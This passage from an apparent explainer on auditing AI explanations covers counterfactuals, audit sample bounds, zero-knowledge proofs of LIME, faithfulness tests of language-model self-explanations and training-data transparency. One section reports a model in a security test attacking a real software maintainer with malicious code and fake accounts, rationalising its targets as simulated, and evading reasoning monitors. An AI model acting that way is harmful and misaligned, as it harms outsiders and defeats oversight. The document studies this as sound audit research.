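The argument works better against lists of important features than against counterfactuals. If SHAP ranks income first and DiCE ranks it ninth, the applicant can't tell which ranking to believe. But two different counterfactuals can both be true: she might have got the loan with €10,000 more income, or with €4,000 less debt. An auditor with query access can verify both by submitting the altered applications. The auditor can't verify that the bank picked the change that matters most. A bank whose model penalises her postcode could truthfully tell her about her income and leave the postcode out. The Court of Justice suggested explaining how far a change in the data would have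 altered the result. Such an explanation is relatively easy to verify, but the bank can also easily select one that works to its advantage.

The advice to ignore explanations also has a legal limit. If the law entitles CK to the principles "actually applied", somebody has to check the explanation itself, even if the model passes a discrimination test.

### Pooling decisions and explanations

A consumer group that collects decisions and explanations from thousands of applicants can't query the model, but it can test each explanation against the decisions that similar people received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data this would take.

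In this setting, the lender's model *f* takes an applicant *x*, described by *d* numbers, and returns one of two decisions. An explanation of that decision is a pair (*Rₓ*, *gₓ*), where *Rₓ* is a region that contains *x* and *gₓ* is a simple rule that should match *f* inside that region. For example, the region might be applicants aged 30 to 40 with incomes between €25,000 and €30,000, and the rule might be to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income. Many methods fit this format at least roughly. Anchors gives a box-shaped region in which the decision is nearly always the same, and LIME implicitly gives a linear rule for a neighbourhood of *x*. SHAP doesn't fit, since it's unclear what its region or rule would be.

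Four quantities describe how good the explanations are and how much they cover:

- The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of applicants in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision. In symbols, *L*(*x*) = Pr[*gₓ*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′) | *x*′ ∈ *Rₓ*], where *x*′ is a random applicant.
- The *explainability loss*, *L*_γ = Pr[*L*(*x*) ≥ γ], is the share of all applicants whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ, a threshold the auditor chooses. If γ is 0.1 and *L*_γ is 0.03, then 3% of applicants received a rule that is wrong for at least a tenth of the people it covers.
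- The *local mass* of an explanation is the share of all applicants who fall in its region.
- The *locality*, λ, is the smallest local mass of any explanation that the lender gives.

The auditor receives *n* randomly drawn applicants, with the decision and explanation for each, and has to estimate *L*_{γ}. The estimate counts as accurate if it lies between *L*_{γ(1+ε₁)} − ε₂ and *L*_{γ(1−ε₁)} + ε₂, where ε₁ is the tolerance in the threshold γ and ε₂ is the tolerance in the estimate.

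Finding other applicants inside a region is difficult. If a region covers one applicant in a million and the group has pooled 100,000 decisions, the pool contains on average 0.1 other cases on which to test the rule, and about nine times in ten it contains none.

The group cannot determine the explainability loss by combining single tests of many explanations. If every region is that small, 100,000 explanations yield about 10,000 tests, nearly all of them the only test of their explanation. Suppose the rule fails in 5% of these tests. Every explanation might be wrong for 5% of the people it covers, or a tenth of the explanations might be wrong half the time and the rest always right. Single tests fail equally often in both cases, but at a threshold of 0.1 the explainability loss is zero in the first case and 10% in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the group needs several tests of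 the same explanation, and fewer than 500 of the 100,000 explanations would get even two.

Theorem 4.1, the lower bound, makes this precise. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct cases in which an auditor learns nothing useful from a region until the number of tests in it reaches a minimum of roughly 1/ε, where ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. They use these cases to prove that, for any auditing method and any desired λ, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor gets an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time if

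*n* ≤ *c*₀ / (ε λ^(1 − *c*₁ε)),

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are fixed constants. When ε is small, the data required therefore grow almost in proportion to 1/λ. The theorem assumes that ε₁ and ε₂ are below 1/48, that γ is below 1/3, that λ is small compared with the tolerances and, roughly, that at least one feature varies continuously. It holds even when every explanation is just a box with a single decision inside.

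Theorem 4.2 gives an upper bound. An auditor can split the data in two and test the explanations from one part on the decisions in the other. Apart from constants and logarithms, this works with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

decisions. With γ and both tolerances at 0.1, that is around 200,000 decisions if every region covers at least one applicant in 20, and around 10 billion if some cover only one in a million.

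The lower bound describes a worst case, so it doesn't show that every lender's explanations are this hard to audit. Its constants are also loose. The proof contains a factor of 1/2592, and the bound formally rules out only audits with far fewer than a million decisions when a region covers one in a million people. Audits become impractical under the bound when regions are much smaller than that, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that regions are often that small when the data have many dimensions. In one example, they place applicants on three concentric spheres, and the model gives those on the middle sphere a different decision from the rest. They prove that any linear rule for a ball-shaped region around a point on the outer sphere is either wrong at least a sixth of the time or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that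 is less than one person in a billion.

Credit applicants' data don't lie on a sphere, and the paper's practical examples of tiny regions come from images. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few columns. The Vienna expert's request also looks sensible in their framework, because a scoring formula is a rule whose region includes everyone. λ is therefore 1, and an auditor can check the formula against every score on the 12-month list. This makes such a formula close to ideal for an auditor, although the Court of Justice held that it isn't a sufficient explanation for a customer.

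In practice, a consumer group would face another obstacle. A letter that gives a woman's debts as the reason for refusal doesn't define a region, so nobody can tell which other applicants the reason should apply to.

The bounds apply to auditors who can't choose which applicants they see. An auditor who can query the model can invent a thousand applicants inside the woman's region and submit them all, so the scarcity of real cases no longer matters. This works only if the auditor knows what realistic applicants in that region look like and the lender's system accepts invented ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that doing so requires an auditor with more access to the model.

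Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call success in their test a necessary but not a sufficient condition for trusting the lender. The model might be harsher on people from one postcode, and the region in the woman's explanation might contain only people who live there. The rule about debts could then match every decision in the region and have a local loss of zero, even though the same debts would not have led to a refusal in another postcode. If the region contains only the woman herself, some rule will always match perfectly, but she would learn from it only that the lender refused her.

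### When explanations make audits cheaper

If the lender is honest, explanations can save an auditor a great deal of work. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studied how many queries it takes to find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature such as sex, meaning that changing that feature alone can alter the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. The auditor needs about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of catching a model that treats the two applications differently in one pair out of a thousand.

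If the model is linear and the lender provides the nearest counterfactual, an auditor needs only one query to check whether the model uses sex. A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and approves the applicant if the total is high enough. The boundary between approval and refusal is therefore flat, and the shortest path across it runs at a right angle to it. The coefficients give the direction of that path, so the difference between an application and its nearest counterfactual is proportional to them. If the lender's counterfactual changes the woman's income and debts but not her sex, the coefficient for sex is zero, and the model ignores sex for every applicant.

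Other explanations help less reliably. A decision tree reaches its result through a series of questions, and the natural explanation is the path that the applicant's data followed through them. On a credit default dataset, an auditor who saw these paths needed 54 queries on average to discover that a tree 15 levels deep used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 by random testing. Typical Anchors explanations on real data also greatly reduced the number of queries, but in the worst case they didn't reduce it at all.

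These results seem to contradict Bordt and colleagues, who call explanations useless to anyone who can query the model. But Yadav and colleagues assume that the auditor knows what kind of model the lender has and that the lender answers truthfully. They note that a lender that answers the whole audit from a different model will escape detection, so they suggest giving the model to a trusted third party who answers instead.

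If only the explanations are false, and not the decisions, the auditor can check a counterfactual in two stages. The auditor first submits it to see whether it reverses the decision, then tests whether a smaller change would also do so. Ruling out a smaller change is much harder, and for some models it's computationally infeasible. The auditor can sample applications closer to the original and look for another reversal, but may miss one. Checking an Anchors explanation can take more queries than a random test for sensitivity, so Yadav and colleagues advise an auditor who suspects lying to do without explanations. Bordt and colleagues agree with that advice.

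### Proving that the lender ran LIME

Two of the three *XAudit* researchers later worked with cryptographers on a way to check explanations from an untrusted lender that won't reveal its model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, which attaches to each explanation a mathematical proof that the lender computed it properly. The customer's computer can check the proof without access to the model's weights.

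Before any customer applies, the lender publishes a *commitment* to its model, a short string computed from the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the lender can't later produce different weights that match it. The lender also fixes LIME's settings, by committing to them or publishing them, and commits to a random number. The model's general design, such as the number of layers, is public.

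When the customer applies, she sends the lender a random number. The lender adds it to the number it committed to earlier and uses the sum to generate LIME's made-up applicants. Neither can steer the sample, because each chose a number without knowing the other's. Without this step, a lender could rerun LIME with fresh samples until it liked the reasons.

The lender then returns the decision, the explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the recipient verify that a statement about secret data is true without learning anything else about the data. The proof covers each step of LIME, showing that the made-up applicants were generated from the agreed random number, that the committed model produced the decisions about them, that the weights follow the formula, and that the linear fit is close to the best possible one.

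The lender supplies a lower bound on the achievable error and shows that the error of its own fit is close to that bound. Optimisation theory provides a standard way to compute the bound, and checking a fit this way is much quicker than repeating the search for the best fit inside the proof.

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three public datasets, two about credit and one about income, with 14 to 23 features. For neural networks with standard LIME, generating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, checking it took up to about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most about 13 kilobytes. A lender could practically generate a proof for individual loan decisions, and almost any phone or laptop could check it.

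The models were very small, however. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each and fewer than a thousand weights, and the random forests, which combine the votes of several decision trees, had only five or six trees. LIME used 300 made-up applicants. Because the cryptographic software works with whole numbers, the researchers had to round the networks' weights, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. These results don't show how much computation a proof would need for a much larger model.

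Simplifying LIME saved time without much harm. When the researchers dropped the distance weights from step 3, the explanations matched the model's decisions near the applicant about as well as before. This is understandable, because the weights hardly distinguished between the made-up applicants in the tests that spread them evenly through a small box around the real one. Even those in the corners had a weight of about 0.93, compared with 1 for an identical applicant.

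Standard LIME gives an empty explanation when an applicant is so far from approval that the model also refuses all the made-up applicants around her, because the linear fit has no difference to explain. Another variant, BorderLIME, solves this by first searching in several directions for a nearby applicant whom the model would approve, and then explaining the decision there. The proof must also cover this search, which raised the time to generate a proof to nearly five minutes and the time to check it to 0.3 seconds.

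A customer who checks the proof verifies that the lender's committed model made the decision and that these reasons came from running LIME correctly on that same model with the fixed settings. She could establish far less from a letter. The lender can't use a harmless model for explanations and another for decisions, or pick a different method or setting for each awkward case.

She has not verified that LIME's reasons are the true ones. The lender chose LIME and its settings, once for everybody, and the objections of Bordt and colleagues apply to that choice too. Yadav and colleagues also point out that a lender could train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocuous explanations. ExpProof would certify those explanations because the lender computed them correctly. Ruling this out would take a further proof about how the lender trained the model. The proof therefore doesn't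 establish the claim "we refused the loan because your debts are too high." To find out whether the debts made a difference, an auditor still has to change them and see whether the decision changes.

Cryptographers have built similar proofs that a whole model is accurate or fair. But *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that certificates based on test data known in advance may not hold for new cases, and proposes using fresh, independent test data instead.

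## Reasons a language model gives for its own decisions

A lender that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can ask the model to decide on an application and then ask it why, without a second program such as LIME. The explanation is easy to get and usually reads well. But the model writes it the way it writes everything else, one likely word at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reason matches what caused the decision.

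### What an outsider can read

Many language models write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model then produces its answer with this text as part of its input, so the reasoning can affect the decision. Researchers use the term self-explanation for an explanation that the model gives afterwards, when someone asks for one, which cannot affect the decision.

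Anyone who can query a model can read its self-explanations. The reasoning text is harder to get, because some providers show outsiders only a summary written by another model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested several models with summarised reasoning. Between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue the task. They think the summarising model, not the model under test, produced these refusals. An auditor who sees only the summaries might therefore report that a model had refused to continue when it had carried on.

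To read the full text, an auditor needs the provider's cooperation or a model whose weights are public.

### Changing one factor at a time

An auditor with query access can test a self-explanation without seeing any reasoning text:

1. Record the decision, the explanation, the exact prompt and the version of the model.
2. Work out what the explanation predicts. If it names a factor as decisive, changing that factor should change the answer. If it rules a factor out, changing that one should make no difference.
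3. Change one factor and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
4. Submit the altered prompt in a new conversation, so that the model can't simply stay consistent with its earlier answer.
5. Repeat each version several times, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions.
6. Compare the answers with the predictions.

Suppose a woman earns €2,400 a month, pays €1,100 a month on existing debts and has been in her job for eight months. A lender's language model recommends refusing her a loan. It explains that her debt payments take up too much of her income, and adds that her time in the job made no difference. The auditor submits four versions of the application 20 times each, with these invented results:

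| Version | Predicted answer | Refusals in 20 runs | Fits the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | Refusal | 20 | Yes |
| Debt payments cut to €300 | Approval | 1 | Yes |
| Time in job raised to six years | Refusal | 4 | No |
| Same facts in a different order | Refusal | 19 | Yes |

The auditor has verified the model's claim that the debts made a difference to this application under this prompt, and has refuted its claim that the job history didn't. Either change alone was usually enough for approval, so the refusal depended on both factors. The last row is a control. If reordering the facts had turned half the refusals into approvals, the auditor couldn't have attributed the third row's result to the change of job history.

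If the model had still refused her with the lower debts, the debts might have been irrelevant, or the short job history might have been enough for a refusal by itself. In both cases, the explanation that the debts were decisive would have been wrong.

Early tests planted a factor in the prompt instead of changing one that was already there. For example, a researcher might add a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model then switches to B, a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the professor. Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to unfaithful accounts in 2023 by showing that models interpret evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seem settled in advance. Yanda Chen and colleagues used planted cues to test reasoning models in 2025 and concluded, in the title of their paper, that these models "don't always say what they think".

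Cue tests work only on models that fall for the cues, because a model that ignores them passes without revealing anything about its explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models fall for cues less and less, so the tests will soon reveal little about the best models. However, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), one set of cues still changed 35% of the answers that gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, gave to standard exam questions.

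### Explanations as predictions

Mayne and colleagues proposed testing whether reading an explanation makes someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions, as it should if the explanation is faithful. This test doesn't depend on tricking the model.

Researchers gave a model a case, such as a description of a patient, and asked whether the patient had heart disease and why. A second model then saw the case, the answer and a similar patient, and predicted what the first model would answer for that patient. It did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The researchers took the similar cases from real records that differed from the original in at most two features, because editing a record can produce a medically implausible patient.

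Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (*A*_with − *A*_without) / (1 − *A*_without),

where *A* is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they deliver 10 of the 30 points available, and NSG is 33%. An NSG of zero means that they don't help, and a negative one means that they mislead.

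Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven public datasets, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with a normalized simulatability gain (NSG) between 11% and 37%. NSG varied widely by subject. Averaged over the models, it was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

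When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Another model's explanation could therefore provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, presumably because models that reach the same answer tend to have similar reasons. The researchers take the small but consistent remainder as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

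The failures matter more to an auditor than the average. Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that it followed the principle of not taking active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, so one altered question was enough to refute the stated principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this dilemma.

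The wider pattern doesn't suggest that models systematically hide biases, although this looks like concealment of one. When the task was to predict a person's income, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the relevant facts, and note that the models had no clear incentive to misreport. A lender's model might have one, for example if the lender had trained it to write explanations that applicants don't contest.

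An auditor can use this method to verify that a model's explanations are informative on average for a given kind of decision, but the average doesn't show whether the explanation given to a particular applicant is misleading.

### Edits that should reverse the answer

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) has the model do the editing. The model first classifies a text, for example by judging a film review positive or negative. It then rewrites the text as lightly as it can to change its own judgement, and classifies the new version. The edit counts as faithful if the judgement changes.

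Kalyvas and colleagues tried this with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with about one billion to more than 70 billion weights. The tasks used film reviews and pairs of sentences in which the first may or may not imply the second. Larger models made successful edits much more often. The correlation between size and success rate was 0.87, and each doubling in size went with an increase of 12 percentage points.

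Other studies found a weaker effect of model size. Mayne and colleagues found steady improvement with size across six Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among proprietary models, and Hase and Potts found that larger models were no more faithful before special training. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size may matter mainly up to a modest level of ability. The editing task also rewards writing skill. A model that changes "dull" to "brilliant" in a review will probably reverse its judgement of the review, whatever the first judgement was based on. A failed edit is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge than a successful edit is that the model has it.

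Kalyvas and colleagues also compared three ways of asking for the edit. In the simplest, they told the model which label the new text should receive. In the second, they asked in the same conversation as the original judgement, which gave the most faithful edits in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. In the third, they told the model to name the key evidence for its judgement and then change that evidence.

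The third prompt produced smaller edits, and more of them fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. But those edits reversed the model's judgement less often. Asking for a rationale made the explanation look more like a person's but describe the model less accurately. The researchers measured this resemblance by overlap with the annotators' marks. They didn't ask readers which explanations they believed, so they haven't shown directly that people would find the human-like ones more convincing.

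The result still matters for audits because an organisation that adjusts its prompt until the explanations satisfy its staff may unknowingly make them less faithful. The auditor should therefore test explanations under the prompt the organisation uses with real applicants.

### Whether such tests suit language models

The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Many of the tests change the input and watch the output, which makes sense only under assumptions that don't hold for language models.

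If an auditor changes one factor in a prompt and the model's answer changes, that factor need not be the cause, because a model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Trivial alterations, even a missing comma, can also change the answer, so two prompts that look alike to a person may differ to the model. A model may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still detect a sentiment in a text after researchers have removed every word that expressed it. Unnatural inputs can trigger refusals or contain patterns that a model exploits.

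An auditor can answer the first two complaints with more queries. Repeating the same query shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed, and harmless rewordings, like the reordered loan application, show how much they depend on form. Mayne and colleagues checked how far randomness limited their own results. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, whereas the explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Most of the shortfall therefore had a cause other than randomness.

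The complaint about ignored input partly supports the test. If a model attributes its answer to certain words but gives the same answer without them, its explanation was wrong about those words. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can count as evidence of unfaithfulness. Using real records, as Mayne and colleagues did, reduces the risk from unnatural inputs.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that a model could explain itself faithfully, since it has no access to the process that produced its answer. The small advantage of self-explanations over other models' explanations counts against the strongest version of this claim. That advantage held even for the Gemma 3 models, which write no reasoning text they could consult. But a model that predicts its own behaviour slightly better than an outsider can is still far from able to report how it decided.

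When a language model gives an applicant's debts as its reason for refusing a loan, an auditor can change the debts and count how often the model refuses. The auditor should claim only that this test shows whether the debts made a difference, which requires no assumption about how the model reasons. The test doesn't show whether the model "thought about" the debts in the way its explanation describes, but an applicant who wants to know what would have got her the loan doesn't need to know that.

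Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking a model to explain itself can alter its decision, so auditors need to change how they work. If a lender normally asks only for a decision but adds a request for reasons for an audit, the auditor is testing a different decision.

### Training a model to explain itself

Hase and Potts tried to train a model to give more faithful reasoning. They ran the model on questions with and without a planted cue, and had a second model read the reasoning and predict the first model's answer to the other version. If the prediction failed, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence. The researchers then trained it to prefer the rewritten text to the original. They rewarded only reasoning that accurately reported whether the model had followed the cue, and did not discourage the model from following it.

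The score measured how well a monitor that reads the reasoning can tell influenced answers from uninfluenced ones. The training raised this score by 35 points, but it raised the accuracy of the predictions on related questions without cues by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't extend to cues that argue against an answer, although the training had covered cues that argue for one.

The smaller figure is more relevant to a refused loan, because an application form seldom contains a planted opinion from a professor. The larger one would help an auditor who worries about a particular kind of improper influence, such as a loan officer's opinion swaying the model. But even if a developer says it has trained a model in this way, someone still has to test the model's explanations. The auditor would also have to test kinds of influence that the training didn't include, since the model may have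 learned to disclose only the ones it was trained on.

### Mythos 5 and the real maintainer

In the studies so far, models answered short questions. AISI had to judge the reasons that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 gave during a long task in which it acted against real people.

In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who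 had no connection to the exercise, into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An auditor can test this as an explanation for the attack. If the model attacked because the maintainer seemed simulated, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

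Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, such as that the account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, or that an attack would affect real people. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Another model generated mock results for its actions, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

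With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparations for an attack as well as attempts. The model might still stop occasionally, but continuing in 25 runs out of 25 makes it unlikely that it would stop in more than about one run in nine.

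The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, and it continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that a plain prohibition ever failed. The prohibition made a large difference to what the model did, while the facts about the maintainer made no visible difference. The attack therefore did not depend on the model's stated reason, that the maintainer was not real.

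This test has a weakness that the loan example lacks, because an auditor can change what a model reads but not what it then infers. Mythos 5 may have discounted the clarifications. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, it answered more often as the attack went on that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers searched those runs for evidence that might have justified the shift and used a model to classify it. The model classified the evidence as counting against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and as supporting a link in one.

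The researchers also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All the invalid arguments they saw supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 83% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the mention of AI coding tools in the maintainer's profile, although such mentions are common among human developers. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026.

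Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence for that cause is indirect, because they lacked information about the training.

Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

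AISI, however, found a gap between answers and conduct in other companies' models too. Six of the seven models in its main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap. An auditor who relies on a single wording could therefore overstate or miss an inconsistency.

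The reasoning text was also incomplete. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model, so anyone looking for signs of concern would have found none in the other runs. Bad reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model justified that behaviour in its reasoning.

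A model's reasons for holding back can be just as informative. In a second experiment, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. But when GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Claude Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. If those reasons are faithful, GPT-5.5 might attack where the obstacles are smaller, and an auditor could test that by removing the obstacles.

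Newer Anthropic models attacked much less, but AISI can't tell whether they have improved. The possibility that the exercise might be a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, came up far more often in their reasoning. It came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the auditor learns little about what it would do elsewhere.

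AISI ran its own tests to verify how the models behaved in its replays, but it used Claude Opus 5, one of the models under investigation, to classify the results and simulate the environment. The findings about the models' reasoning depend more on access to transcripts. AISI read full, unredacted transcripts under an agreement with Anthropic, while the public has only selected excerpts. An outsider with query access could still ask a model whether an action is harmful and then see whether it takes that action in a simulation. AISI has also given the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review.

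## Data explanations: what a model was trained on

AISI had little information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, and most outsiders know even less about a model's training data. An organisation that explains its data can make three claims: that certain data about a person was used in a particular decision, that the model was trained on certain data, and that it was not trained on certain other data.

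A claim about the data used in one decision is the easiest to check. Suppose a lender logs the income, debts and payment history that its model used to refuse a woman a loan. An auditor with records access can check those figures against her payslips and the credit bureau's file, neither of which the lender wrote. An auditor with model access can test whether the model used the figures by entering them and comparing the result with the recorded score. If the model had also used something missing from the log, the two scores would often differ. An auditor without such access has only the lender's own list of what the model used, which may leave out as much as Facebook's Ad Preferences page did.

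A large language model is trained on trillions of words, and its weights contain no list of sources. The developer has the records but usually publishes only a summary, which leaves an external auditor without a detailed document to check claims about the training data against.

### Public summaries

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The requirement took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline".

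The company identifies itself and the model, states the types of data and their overall size, and describes its sources by category, such as public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites and users' data. It gives sizes in broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). For scraped websites, it lists the 10% of domains that supplied the most content, though small companies may list fewer.

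A newspaper that finds its website on the list learns that the company copied pages from it, but not which articles. If the website isn't listed, the newspaper learns almost nothing, because the site may be among the other 90%. The newspaper's server logs may show that the company's crawler visited, which would refute a claim that it never did, but they can't show what the company did with the copies.

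The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies and can demand documents from them. But according to the Act's preamble, the office should monitor compliance without assessing the training data work by work, so an author can't expect it to look for a particular book.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to provide a high-level summary of their training data. They must describe where the data came from, when they collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). A developer can truthfully say that the data contains copyrighted material without naming any work. The law gives outsiders no right to inspect the data behind the summary. According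 to *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), developers tended to make "general and unverifiable claims" about their training data. A summary can satisfy the law and still consist largely of such claims.

Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the Californian law at the end of 2025. The company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments and argues, among other things, that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction in early March 2026. To succeed on its trade secrets claim, xAI had to show that the information it would disclose qualified as secret, and its case was too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The refusal did not settle whether the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts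 Become the Regulator*. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute filed a brief in support of transparency on 22 July, according to the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Outsiders can also test the model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the membership inference attack, in which a tester uses a model's outputs to judge whether a particular record was in its training data. With a language model, the tester usually looks at the probability the model assigns to each token of a text. Training on a text raises these probabilities, so unusually high ones suggest that the text was in the training data. The tester needs grey-box access to see the probabilities, because the model's written output doesn't show them.

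But a text can also score highly because it is simple or resembles many others. Researchers often evaluated their tests on texts from before and after a model's training cutoff, so a test could succeed just by detecting references to recent events.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with a randomised experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and recipe. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, and chose one from each pair at random. They then repeated the model's 50-billion-token second stage of training with the chosen documents in place of some of the original data. They compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which was trained on the rest of the data in the same order.

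Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted into the model's training data also became more probable, by 0.042 per token on a logarithmic scale, apparently because the model had trained on other papers. Inserting a particular paper added only another 0.023. A tester who saw only the total increase could easily conclude that the model had trained on that paper when it had trained only on others in the field.

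Even with this ideal comparison model, which no real outsider would have, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents absent from the training data detected only 3.8% of those that appeared in it once. Better scoring and a separate threshold for each type of document raised that to 31%. Without any comparison model, the tests did little better than guessing.

Suppose a publisher runs the 3.8% version on 10,000 articles, and the model trained on 100 of them. The test flags about four of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so about 96% of the flagged articles were not in the training data. If the model had trained on half of the articles, 79% of the flags would be correct. A negative result is even less informative, because an article with a 50% chance of having been in the training data still has a 49% chance after the test fails to flag it.

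Whole collections are much easier to test than single documents. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one from each pair. They needed 14 pairs when the comparison model was trained separately from the same recipe, and 87 when it was the published version from before the final training stage. However, the tester needs to match each document the model may have seen with a similar one it certainly hasn't seen.

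### The missing comparison

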